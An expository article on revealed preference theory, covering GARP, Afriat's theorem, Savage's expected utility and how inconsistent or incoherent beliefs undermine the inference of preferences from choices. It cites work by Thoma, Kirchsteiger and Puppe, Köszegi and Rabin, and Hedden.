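# Revealed preference and utility maximisation when an agent's beliefs are inconsistent

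## What does it mean for choices to reveal a preference?

Revealed preference is a method of inferring what an agent wants from what it chooses. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a shopper, a firm, a committee or a computer program. If a shopper who could afford either an apple or a pear takes the apple, an economist records a preference for the apple. If enough of these records are consistent with one another, the economist can describe the shopper as maximising a quantity called utility. Paul Samuelson proposed the method in 1938. Earlier economists had explained purchases by the pleasure that goods bring, and later by buyers' mental rankings of goods. Samuelson wanted to define preference by choice alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006).

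Choosing between apples and pears is an easy case because the shopper knows what each one is. Someone who buys travel insurance or a used car chooses partly on a belief about what will happen, so the purchase is evidence about both wants and beliefs. The standard theory separates the two by assuming that the agent's beliefs are consistent. When the beliefs are inconsistent, the agent's preferences may form a cycle, fit no utility function, or leave the agent with no option it likes best.

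### Menus, preferences and utility

A menu is the set of options from which an agent must choose on one occasion. A choice function is a rule that gives, for each menu, the option or options the agent would choose. If a café offers soup, salad and pie, the choice function covers the menu of all three, and also the menu of soup and salad that remains when the pie runs out. It can return two options if the agent would be content with either, but it always returns at least one.

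An agent strictly prefers soup to pie if it ranks soup higher, and weakly prefers soup to pie if it ranks soup at least as high. It is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one of them to the other. They are transitive if, whenever the agent weakly prefers soup to salad and salad to pie, it also weakly prefers soup to pie.

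A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent strictly prefers and equal numbers where it is indifferent. For a diner who prefers soup to salad and salad to pie, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 work, as do 100, 7 and 0, because only the order matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the theorem that, on a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Infinite sets can require a further condition. For example, an agent that always wants more of one good, and considers a second good only to break ties, has complete and transitive preferences over all quantities of the two, but no utility function fits them.

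"Best" can mean either optimal or maximal. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every option on the menu, and maximal if the agent strictly prefers no other option to it. In *Reason and Justice*, Amartya Sen (2016) shows that an option can be maximal without being optimal when preferences are incomplete. Suppose the diner prefers both soup and salad to pie but cannot rank soup against salad, even as equals. Then soup and salad are both maximal, and no option is optimal. Sen thinks the diner can reasonably choose either one and should only avoid the pie. When preferences are complete, every maximal option is also optimal.

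An observer needs a rule to infer preferences from choices. Under the simplest rule, soup counts as at least as good as salad for an agent if the agent would choose soup from some menu that also contains salad. People disagree about how much this reveals about the agent's mind. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, preferences are automatically complete, since an agent facing a menu has to choose something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent may lack a judgement about some pairs of options.

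### When choices fit together

A person's choices can imply contradictory preferences, and economists have several conditions for detecting this. One is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which concerns two options at a time. If an agent would choose soup from some menu that also offers salad, then it must not choose salad and reject soup from any menu that offers both. A diner breaks the axiom if they choose soup when the café has only soup and salad, but choose salad when it also has pie.

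The same diner violates contraction consistency, which Sen calls property alpha. It requires that an agent who would choose an option from a menu still be willing to choose it when other options are removed. Since the diner chose salad when soup and pie were also available, they should be willing to choose it when the only alternative is soup. Contraction consistency is weaker than the weak axiom. Suppose a second diner would accept either soup or salad when those are the only dishes, but would accept only soup when pie is also available. This diner satisfies contraction consistency, because soup is still acceptable when pie is removed. They violate the weak axiom, because they would accept salad from the shorter menu but not from the longer one, even though soup is available on both.

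Both conditions have well-known counterexamples. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna declines the last apple in the basket out of politeness, though she would have taken it if there had also been an orange. In another, a visitor stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but leaves on the next visit when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Neither guest seems confused. The visitor learned something about the host from the longer menu, and so changed their opinion of staying for tea. Defenders of contraction consistency reply that it applies only to changes of menu that leave the agent's information unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* questions this reply because it may be hard to identify those changes without relying on conditions of the same kind.

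The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, deals with purchases at known prices, and it looks at chains of any length. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods reveals a weak preference for it over every bundle that cost no more that day. Over every bundle that cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because the shopper could have had the cheaper bundle and a little more of everything besides. GARP forbids any chain of these preferences that returns to its start and has a strict link in it. (A stricter relative, the strong axiom, also forbids such circles among different bundles when every link is weak.)

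Here is a pattern that breaks GARP. A shopper has 2 coins to spend each day, and prices are in coins per kilo.

| Day | Rice | Beans | Lentils | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 kilo of rice |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 kilo of beans |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 kilo of lentils |

On Monday the shopper bought rice when a kilo of beans cost less, which reveals a strict preference for rice over beans. Tuesday's purchase reveals a preference for beans over lentils, and Wednesday's reveals a preference for lentils over rice. No two of these days conflict, since on each day the shopper could not afford a kilo of the third good, but the three preferences together form a cycle.

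### Afriat's theorem

A shopper who maximises utility, and who always wants more, must satisfy GARP. A violation would be a closed chain of bundles in which each has at least as much utility as the next and at least one has strictly more, so some bundle would have more utility than itself. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the less obvious converse, that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function fits all of them.

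The phrase "always wants more" excludes shoppers who are indifferent between all bundles. Such a shopper would maximise utility whatever they bought, so a constant utility function fits any data. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, rule out this case with the mild assumption that close to any bundle there is another that the shopper strictly prefers. If the data satisfy GARP, the theorem then gives a utility function that is continuous, rises with every good, and is concave. Concavity roughly means that extra units of a good never become more valuable as the shopper gets more of it.

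The proof builds the function out of the purchases. Write *x*ₜ for the bundle bought on day *t* and *p*ₜ for that day's prices. GARP guarantees that one can find a utility level *u*ₜ for each purchase, and a positive number *λ*ₜ for the worth of an extra coin that day, such that for every pair of days *s* and *t*

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ (cost of *x*ₛ at prices *p*ₜ − cost of *x*ₜ at prices *p*ₜ).

Suppose rice had cost 3 on Wednesday instead of 1. Wednesday's purchase then says nothing about rice, and the circle is broken. Utility levels of 3 for the rice, 2 for the beans and 1 for the lentils satisfy all the inequalities, with *λ* equal to 1, 1 and 2. For a bundle of *r* kilos of rice, *b* of beans and *l* of lentils, Afriat's recipe gives as its utility the smallest of three quantities:

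- 2*r* + *b* + 3*l* + 1
- 3*r* + 2*b* + *l*
- 2(3*r* + 3*b* + 2*l*) − 3

Each line contains one day's prices. On Monday the shopper can spend at most 2, so the first line caps Monday's utility at 3, which a kilo of rice reaches. The second line caps Tuesday's utility at 2, which the beans reach, and the third caps Wednesday's at 1, which the lentils reach. So each purchase gave the shopper the most utility they could afford that day.

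Other functions would fit these three days just as well. *Revealed Rationality* (Isaiah Andrews, 2026) makes the general point that many utility functions may be compatible with one finite set of purchases. Passing the test shows that the shopper behaved as if maximising some utility function, but it does not identify that function or show that the shopper consulted one.

### Maximal options and cycles

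Consumer theory started from prices and budgets, but economists including Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen later dropped these and studied choices from arbitrary menus. *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (Bossert and Suzumura 2007) describes choices in this tradition as rational if there is a preference relation under which the agent's picks from every menu are the optimal options, or the maximal ones. If the agent must pick something from every menu, that relation must give every menu at least one maximal option.

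If an agent's preferences are transitive and the menu is finite, the menu contains at least one option to which the agent strictly prefers no other. We can find one by starting with any option and repeatedly moving to one that the agent strictly prefers. By transitivity, the agent strictly prefers each new option to all the earlier ones, so the search never returns to an option it has left. Since the menu is finite, the search must eventually stop, and it stops only when the agent strictly prefers nothing else on the menu.

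The argument works as long as the search never returns to its starting point, but a preference cycle lets it return. Suppose the diner strictly prefers soup to salad, salad to pie, and pie to soup. The search then never ends. Every dish has another that beats it, so none is maximal and none is optimal. No utility function fits either, since soup's number would have to exceed salad's, salad's would have to exceed pie's, and pie's would have to exceed soup's. The diner can still choose a dish, but whichever they choose from the full menu, they would have turned it down in one of the three pairs, so they break contraction consistency. A cycle does not always rule out a maximal dish. If the menu also includes a curry that the diner prefers to all three dishes, the curry is maximal despite the cycle among the others.

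### Choice under uncertainty

So far the agent has known what each option is, but often it knows only what an option would lead to in different circumstances. The philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates this with someone deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. The numbers in the table below are utilities added to her example.

| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy |
|---|---|---|
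| Live on the boat | life afloat, no storm damage (10) | life afloat, storm damage (0) |
| Stay in town | life as usual (6) | life as usual (6) |

What this person should do depends on how likely they think the boat is to be sound. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. This requires that a proposition certain to be true has credence 1, and that if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences. A partition divides all the possibilities into cases of which exactly one is true, so coherent credences across a partition add up to 1.

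The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that the option will lead to it. If the agent has a credence of 0.7 that the boat is seaworthy, living on it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and staying in town has 6. If the credence is 0.5, living on the boat has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers to stay in town. The preference reverses because a belief has changed, while the agent's tastes stay the same.

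Utilities can be averaged only if they measure more than the order of preference. The usual way to measure such utilities is with gambles. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. This method assumes that the traveller already has probabilities. *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes how Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had shown how to go the other way, taking the value of money as given and inferring a person's probabilities from the odds at which the person will bet.

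In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. His theory has a set of states of the world, a set of consequences, and acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state. It starts only from the agent's preferences between acts, which must be complete and transitive and meet several further conditions. One is that if two acts have the same consequence in some states, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what that shared consequence is. Savage proved that if the preferences meet all the conditions, there is a probability function and a utility function such that the agent weakly prefers one act to another exactly when the first act's expected utility is at least as high as the second's. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point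 and a unit, as with temperature scales.

The theorem requires strong assumptions. There must be infinitely many states, because one condition lets the agent split any possible event into two smaller possible ones, as *Expected utility and mathematical expectation* explains. The agent must also have a preference between every pair of acts, including acts that nobody will ever offer. The probabilities are unique only under the convention that a consequence is worth the same in every state, and according to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, no choice could refute that convention.

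### Three forms of inconsistent belief

Savage's theorem derives coherent credences from an agent's preferences if those preferences satisfy its axioms. It does not show that an agent's preferences will satisfy them. If an agent forms its preferences by consulting inconsistent beliefs, those preferences can violate the axioms. Beliefs can be inconsistent in three different ways.

The first is plain contradiction. A concert-goer believes that the last train leaves at 11:00, that the concert will end at 11:30, and that she will hear the whole concert and catch that train. At least one of these beliefs is false, though she may never have considered them together. She turns down a hotel room because she believes she will catch the train, and turns down a friend's offer to leave early because she believes she will stay to the end. In a table like the one for the boat, no column could describe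 a world in which all her beliefs are true.

Credences can be incoherent without any outright contradiction. A football fan gives the home team a 0.6 chance of winning, a 0.3 chance of drawing and a 0.3 chance of losing. Each figure is sensible by itself, but exactly one of the three results will happen, so the credences should add up to 1, and they add up to 1.2. The columns of the table are correct, but a sum that uses these credences as weights is not an average.

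Beliefs can also shift with the menu, with the description of an option, or with what the agent already holds. A racegoer gives a horse a 0.2 chance of winning before buying a ticket on it and a 0.4 chance afterwards, having learned nothing new about the horse. The racegoer's credences may be coherent at both times, so each decision can have a table with proper weights, but the weights change between the two decisions for no reason that bears on the race. The visitor who fled the cocaine, by contrast, changed an opinion with the menu after learning something about the host.

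## Can choices reveal preferences if beliefs are unknown or shifting?

An observer can see which option an agent chose, but not what the agent believed about it. Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Under the simplest rule of revealed preference, the observer infers that Sam prefers eating the wasabi to leaving it, and expects Sam to do the same tomorrow. That prediction is wrong, because Sam now knows it isn't avocado cream and will avoid it.

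### The objection from belief

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He argued that its defenders reasonably want testable theories, but wrongly conclude that economists must avoid all mention of subjective states such as beliefs. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, still calls revealed preference theory completely untenable. He takes a preference to be an agent's own ranking of the options in light of everything the agent considers relevant.

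Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, borrows Sam's case from Johanna Thoma and spells out the argument behind it. Sam prefers vegetarian food and orders falafel because he believes it is vegetarian. If he believed otherwise, he would order something else, although his preference would be the same. One preference can therefore lead to different choices, so a preference cannot simply be a pattern of choice. Defining belief by behaviour as well does not help, because an observer can work out beliefs from behaviour only by already knowing the preferences. Consumer theory mostly avoids the problem by assuming that shoppers know all they need to know about the goods.

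### Two replies

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that the economist must know something about the agent's beliefs. She includes those beliefs in the description of the options. If Sam chooses wasabi over nothing because she mistakes it for avocado cream, the economist should describe her as choosing what she took to be avocado cream over nothing. A preference can still be a pattern of choice among options described in this way. Thoma calls her concession a "limited mentalism". The economist must find out what the agent believes about the options, but not what motivates her.

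This approach needs a rule for describing options. Thoma's rule is that a description must fit the agent's beliefs about what each action is and what it will lead to, and must include any feature the agent believes an option has if its presence or absence would change her choice. Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who drinks coffee one morning, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. "Tea before a meeting" and "tea on an ordinary day" must then be different options, while the description can leave out the colour of the cup.

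Beck objects that the meeting matters, unlike the cup, because the drinker cares about her nerves but not about crockery. Knowing which features belong in the description therefore requires knowing something about her preferences, which Thoma had hoped to leave out. The objection is stronger against Thoma's account of what a preference is than against her method. An economist could discover that the meeting matters, without asking why, by observing what the drinker orders when she has one and when she doesn't.

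When beliefs are inconsistent, the more serious difficulty is a proviso in Thoma's rule, which requires the description to fit the agent's beliefs only "provided the agent's relevant beliefs are mutually consistent". The concert-goer discussed earlier expects to hear the whole concert and still catch the last train, although by her own beliefs the train leaves first. Describing her option as "stay to the end and catch the train" contradicts her beliefs about the times, while "stay to the end and miss the train" contradicts her belief that she will catch it. The rule does not settle which description the economist should use.

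Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are more than patterns of choice. On their view, mentalism, beliefs and preferences are real states of an agent, as real as electrons, which physicists also cannot observe directly. Their main opponents are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 for a "mindless economics" in which theories are tested only against choices, and two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists, for example, use pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. Dietrich and List also see no reason for economists to ignore what people say, or physiological evidence, if it bears on what people believe.

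Dietrich and List, who defend mentalism, agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not try to reduce decision theory to neuroscience. They also argue that mentalism is compatible with using choices as evidence, and conflicts only with the view that preferences are nothing more than choices. In practice their position is fairly close to Thoma's, since both allow economists to use information about beliefs. Mentalism has the advantage that it can accurately describe the concert-goer as having conflicting beliefs, but it does not show how much of her behaviour comes from those beliefs and how much from her tastes.

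### Salmon, frog legs and steak

If an agent's beliefs change from one menu to the next, an observer may mistake the change for a contradiction in the agent's tastes. Kirchsteiger and Puppe (1996), in *Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences*, illustrate this with a woman who eats in three unfamiliar restaurants on three evenings. They adapted the story from a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

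| Evening | Menu | Her view of the steak | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | salmon ($2.50), steak ($4.00) | probably poor | salmon |
| Second | salmon ($2.50), frog legs ($4.50) | none on offer | frog legs |
| Third | steak ($4.00), frog legs ($4.50) | good | steak |

A diner has transitive tastes. She likes good steak best, then frog legs, then salmon, and poor steak least. She also thinks that a restaurant serving frog legs must have a good kitchen, so she trusts its steak. Each evening she chooses between two dishes and picks the one she expects to like more. Yet an observer who records only the names of the dishes will infer that she prefers salmon to steak, steak to frog legs, and frog legs to salmon, which is a preference cycle.

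Like the visitor who left when the host offered cocaine, this diner has learned something from the menu. Her inference may be wrong. Kirchsteiger and Puppe point out that her choices depend on what she believes about the two steaks, which could have been identical. A diner whose confidence in the steak rose and fell with the menu for no reason would make the same choices, so the choices alone do not show whether her beliefs changed sensibly.

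The cycle also appears only when the observer puts the three evenings together. If a restaurant offered all three dishes, the diner would see the frog legs, trust the kitchen and order the steak. She would have one set of beliefs about that menu and a best option on it. (Incoherent credences can produce cycles within a single menu, which is a different problem.)

### How small a change in belief is enough?

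The diner's opinion of the steak changed a great deal, but a slight change can have the same effect. Suppose she maximises expected utility and assigns utilities of 5 to salmon, 5.05 to frog legs, 10 to a good steak and 0 to a poor one. When the other dish is salmon, her credence that the steak is good is 0.49, so the steak has an expected utility of 4.9 and she orders the salmon. When the other dish is frog legs, her credence is 0.51, so the steak has an expected utility of 5.1 and she orders the steak. She also prefers frog legs to salmon, so a difference of 0.02 in one credence is enough to make her choices cyclic.

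Kirchsteiger and Puppe proved that something similar can happen under almost any sensible way of choosing. In their model, the quality of all three dishes is uncertain, so the diner does not know which of the six possible strict rankings is right. For each menu of two dishes, she has coherent credences over the six rankings, and a rule turns those credences into a choice of exactly one dish. The only condition on the rule is that if she is certain she prefers one of the two dishes, she chooses it. They showed that for every such rule and every positive distance, however small, there are three sets of credences, one for each menu, that lie within that distance of one another and make her choices cycle.

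The proof uses four of the six rankings, which can be placed at the corners of a square. Each ranking runs from best to worst.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | salmon, frog legs, steak | salmon, steak, frog legs |
| Bottom | frog legs, steak, salmon | steak, frog legs, salmon |

At each corner of the square, the diner is certain of that corner's ranking, and at other points she divides her credence among several rankings. Along the top edge she is certain that she prefers salmon to frog legs, so she chooses salmon from that pair. Along the bottom edge she is certain of the opposite and chooses frog legs. Her choice must switch somewhere in between, so a border runs across the square from left to right. She also chooses frog legs over steak along the left edge and steak over frog legs along the right edge, so another border runs from top to bottom.

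Kirchsteiger and Puppe use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, to prove that the two borders must meet. At the meeting point, an arbitrarily small change in credence can switch her choice between salmon and frog legs, or between frog legs and steak, in either direction. If she would choose salmon over steak there, small changes in her beliefs on the other two menus can make her choose steak over frog legs and frog legs over salmon, which completes the cycle from the restaurants. If she would choose steak over salmon, small changes the other way complete the reverse cycle. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the meeting point is a three-way tie, so it is not surprising that a small change in credence can break it in any direction.

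The theorem establishes only that some beliefs would lead to a cycle, although Kirchsteiger and Puppe write in their abstract that "cyclic choices will be observed". In the numerical example, if the diner's credence in a good steak had gone from 0.8 to 0.9, she would have ordered steak both times. Menus could influence an agent for a lifetime without her ever choosing in a cycle, if her beliefs stay well away from the points where she would be indifferent between options.

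The theorem also requires the diner's beliefs to differ at least slightly between menus. If she has the same credences for every menu, she can follow whichever ranking she thinks most probable, and her choices will be transitive because each ranking is.

Kirchsteiger and Puppe recognised that their cycles might be extremely rare. They describe a rule under which an agent picks salmon over frog legs unless it is certain that it prefers the frog legs, and treats the other pairs in a similar way. Under that rule, cycles arise only for beliefs at the very edge of what is possible. A further theorem excludes such rules by requiring the agent to follow preferences of which it is nearly certain, and to respond in the right direction when a dish becomes more likely to be the better one. The beliefs that lead to cycles then fill a region of positive volume, even if the beliefs for different menus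 must be very close together. That volume may still be tiny, and neither theorem gives an estimate of how often real agents' beliefs fall inside the region.

### Redescribing the options

An obvious reply is that the observer has described the options badly. Steak the diner believes is good and steak she believes is poor are different options. If the observer lists them separately, her preferences no longer form a cycle. She prefers the steak she believes is good to frog legs, frog legs to salmon, and salmon to the steak she believes is poor.

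Kirchsteiger and Puppe accept that this description is available, but think its drawbacks are too great. An observer normally has to list the options before seeing any choices. Inspecting the steaks would not help with this, because the diner acts on her beliefs about the meat, which may be false. If the observer treats the two steaks as different options only because doing so removes a cycle already seen, the observer has assumed, rather than tested, that the diner's choices are transitive. Kirchsteiger and Puppe cite Anand, who concluded that "transitivity is a matter of language, not of behaviour" after showing in 1990 that any intransitive behaviour can be described as transitive, and vice versa.

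At the extreme, an observer could treat the same dish on different menus as different options, so that steak offered with salmon and steak offered with frog legs would count as two options. No option would then appear on more than one menu, so no choices could violate contraction consistency or the weak axiom, and the diner's choice from one menu would not help predict her choice from another.

Thoma's more moderate rule separates the two steaks because the diner believes they differ in quality and would choose differently without that belief. The theory can still fail a test under this description. If the diner has good reason to trust the kitchen and still orders salmon when she could have steak, she contradicts the ranking the observer attributed to her. But to apply the rule, the observer needs evidence of her beliefs that does not come from the choices in dispute. The observer could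 ask her, which Dietrich and List would allow, or offer her a bet.

### Separating mistaken beliefs from tastes

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose using bets to identify an agent's beliefs, and then using those beliefs to work out its tastes. In their simplest example, an experimenter is about to flip a fair coin. A correct bet on heads gives a person a 0.55 chance of winning a dollar, while a correct bet on tails gives her a 0.45 chance. If she bets on tails, she presumably thinks tails is more likely, as long as she wants the dollar equally however the coin lands.

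A more elaborate bet measures her exact credence in tails, *p*. She names a cut-off *q* between 0 and 1, and the experimenter then draws a number *r* at random from the same range. If *r* is below *q*, she gets a bet that pays a dollar with probability 1 − *r* if the coin lands tails. Otherwise she gets a bet that pays a dollar with probability *r* if it lands heads. Her overall chance of winning is *p*(1 − *r*) with the tails bet and (1 − *p*)*r* with the heads bet. The tails bet is better exactly when *r* is less than *p*, so she does best by naming *p* as her cut-off.

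Suppose she names 0.5 before seeing any flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row, and 0.45 after six tails. Her answers could come from the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads, or from a strange liking for bets on whichever side has not come up lately. Köszegi and Rabin think the gambler's fallacy is far more plausible.

Once the observer knows about the mistake, choices that looked erratic can reveal stable tastes. Köszegi and Rabin imagine two people, Giles and Fiona, who both value an amount of money by its square root. Giles always gives heads and tails a credence of 0.5. Fiona does too at first, but after six heads she gives tails 0.55. Let us offer them two gambles (the amounts are added here):

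- Gamble A pays $9 on heads and $16 on tails.
- Gamble B pays $17 on heads and $9 on tails.

Giles always chooses B, since its expected utility is about 3.56 and A's is 3.5. Fiona also chooses B at first, but after six heads she puts A's expected utility at 3.55 and B's at about 3.51, so she switches to A. An observer who didn't know about the fallacy might conclude that Fiona's taste for risk keeps changing, when in fact she has the same tastes as Giles and the fallacy explains her switch.

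The same method can reveal beliefs that shift with the agent's condition. Köszegi and Rabin describe a person who bets on what she will order at a future meal. She bets on a full meal if she is hungry when she places the bet, and on an appetiser if she has just eaten. Her actual order depends only on how hungry she is at the meal, so her bets show that she expects her present appetite to last. The stakes must be small, or she might choose her order to win the bet.

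The elaborate bet can fail to detect incoherent credences, because it relies on a person's credences in an event and in its opposite adding up to 1. The football fan has credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 in a win, a draw and a loss. If he works out the chance that the team will not win by adding the last two figures, he gets 0.6, the same as for a win. He then prefers the bet on a win whenever *r* is below 0.5, so he names 0.5. By the same reasoning, he names 0.25 for a draw and 0.25 for a loss. The experimenter records three credences that add up to 1 and does not learn that the fan's own credences add up to 1.2.

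Even when an agent is coherent, its bets identify its beliefs only if we assume something about its tastes. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, considers an agent who is always indifferent between receiving one prize if an event happens and another if it does not, and receiving the same prizes the other way round. The agent might have a credence of 1/2 in the event, which is the natural conclusion, or it might have a credence of 1/3 and value every prize twice as much if the event happens. Its choices would be exactly the same, because the lower credence and the higher value cancel out. Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge one common form of this problem. Someone who owns shares will be poorer if the market falls, and so may value a dollar more in that case, which affects how she bets on the market.

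Köszegi and Rabin reply that economists who assume people make no mistakes also rely on assumptions that choices cannot test. A person who always chooses cake over a painful death could, in principle, be happier with the painful death if someone imposed it on her without giving her a choice, and nothing she chose could rule this out. Economists dismiss this possibility because it is absurd, and Köszegi and Rabin want to dismiss a taste for betting against recent coin flips for the same reason. That seems fair for coins, but the approach is harder to apply when several explanations are plausible. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetic and then asks for it during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to her preferences if she had underestimated the pain, but the earlier one is better if she lost her resolve.

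### When an agent misses an implication

Bets can reveal other beliefs besides numerical credences. In *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026) use them to detect whether an agent has noticed that one statement implies another. Suppose a bet pays if it snows tomorrow. Adding a second way to win, "it snows tomorrow evening", should make the bet no more attractive, since anyone who wins in the second way has already won in the first. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin therefore say that an agent perceives that one statement implies another if adding the first statement as a way to win never makes a bet that already pays on the second more attractive to the agent.

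A bet of this kind could reveal the concert-goer's inconsistency. An observer could offer her one ticket that pays if she misses the last train, and another that pays if she either misses the train or hears the whole concert. Given the times she believes, anyone who hears the whole concert misses the train, so the two tickets are worth the same. If she would pay more for the second ticket, she has not drawn that conclusion from the times. The observer would first have to use other bets to check that she is sure of the times.

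Piermont and Zuazo-Garin use an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman as their example. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice. 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Participants ranked these possibilities rather than betting on them, but Piermont and Zuazo-Garin infer that such people would also pay extra for a bet on "bank teller" if it paid on "feminist bank teller" as well.

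Further bets could help explain the error. Some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Others may have taken "bank teller and feminist" to mean that Linda is at least one of the two. To distinguish these readings, the experimenter can offer a bet on "bank teller and feminist", then add "bank teller" as another way to win. People who took "and" to mean "either" will see no value in the addition, while those who took "bank teller" to exclude feminists will. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that, under weak conditions, an agent's preferences over such bets determine a full list of the situations it thinks possible, and which statements it takes to be true in each.

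One strict preference is enough to show that an agent has missed an implication, but showing that it has noticed one takes far more evidence, because the agent must be indifferent to the addition whatever other ways of winning the bet includes. *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) covers the opposite mistake. It attributes many common errors to seeing implications that do not hold, as when someone treats two different events as the same.

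Missing an implication can also lead an agent to choose an option that is worse in every case. In Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's example, one act pays 4 if Linda is a bank teller and 2 if she is not. Another pays 3 if she is a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, and 1 if she is not a bank teller. The first act always pays 1 more. But someone might think that Linda could be a feminist bank teller without being a bank teller. In that situation the first act pays 2, while the second might pay 3 or 1, since both of its conditions seem to hold. If this person thinks the situation is likely enough, they may choose the second act, even though they always prefer more money.

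## What is expected utility when credences are incoherent?

Formulas for expected utility that always agree when an agent's credences are coherent can give different answers when the credences are incoherent, so "maximise expected utility" is no longer a single instruction. Alexander Pruss (2019) lists five procedures for deciding which bets to accept, all of which count as maximising expected utility. An observer who knew an agent's tastes and all its credences might therefore still be unable to predict its choices.

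### Two ways to price a bet

Suppose a bet pays £100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. The obvious view is that someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain should be willing to pay up to £60 for it. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, calls the rule behind this view Ramsey's thesis, after Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. The agent multiplies its credence that the bet will win by the stake, which is the amount a winning bet pays. It must buy the bet at any price below the result, must refuse at any price above it, and may do either at exactly that price. The same threshold applies to selling, so the agent in the example should sell the bet for anything over £60. Pettigrew assumes that the agent is neutral about risk and values every pound equally, which lets us treat pounds as units of utility.

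In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) argues that an agent should evaluate a bet as it evaluates any other act, by adding up the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in that outcome. When the credences are incoherent, this sum is not strictly an expectation, so Hedden calls it "schmexpected utility". But the formula still produces a number for each act, and he thinks the reasons for choosing the act with the highest number are as good as they are when the credences are coherent.

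The two rules can disagree. Pettigrew describes a man called Cináed, who has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.2 that it will not. Someone offers him £65 for a bet under which he must pay out £100 if it rains. Under Ramsey's thesis he must accept, since £65 is more than £60. Under Hedden's rule, he considers that he will end up £35 poorer if it rains and £65 richer if it stays dry:

0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8

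Refusing scores 0, so he must refuse.

The disagreement comes from the £65, which Cináed receives whatever the weather. Ramsey's thesis counts it in full. Hedden's rule weights it by Cináed's credences in rain and no rain, which add up to only 0.8, so it contributes just £52 to the sum. The payout counts for £60 under both rules. Pruss gives an example in which the distortion goes the other way. By Hedden's method, someone with a credence of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation would value a certain $5.50 at $6.60. They would refuse to pay $5.50 for a ticket that wins $10 if the proposition is true, because they value the ticket at only $6.

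Credences are negation incoherent if, as in both these cases, the agent's credences in a proposition and in its negation do not add up to 1. Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, work out the price at which a negation-incoherent agent breaks even under Hedden's rule. Writing *c*(*A*) for the agent's credence in *A*, the price of a bet that pays £1 if *A* is true is

*c*(*A*) / (*c*(*A*) + *c*(not *A*)).

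For Cináed this is 0.6/0.8, or 75p in the pound, so he would sell the £100 bet only for more than £75. At any price between £60 and £75, he would sell under one rule but not the other. If his credences in rain and no rain had added up to 1, the denominator would have been 1 and the two rules would have given the same result.

Hedden proposed his rule as part of an objection to the Dutch book argument for coherent credences. The argument is that an agent with incoherent credences will accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together lose money whatever happens. The argument relies on Ramsey's thesis to establish which bets the agent will accept. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a formula for the value of a bet that weights the losing case by 1 minus the agent's credence in winning.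 The formula doesn't allow for an agent like Cináed, whose credence in losing is some other number. Hedden's expected utility objection is that such an agent has no reason to trade at the prices the argument requires.

### Testing the rules on extreme credences

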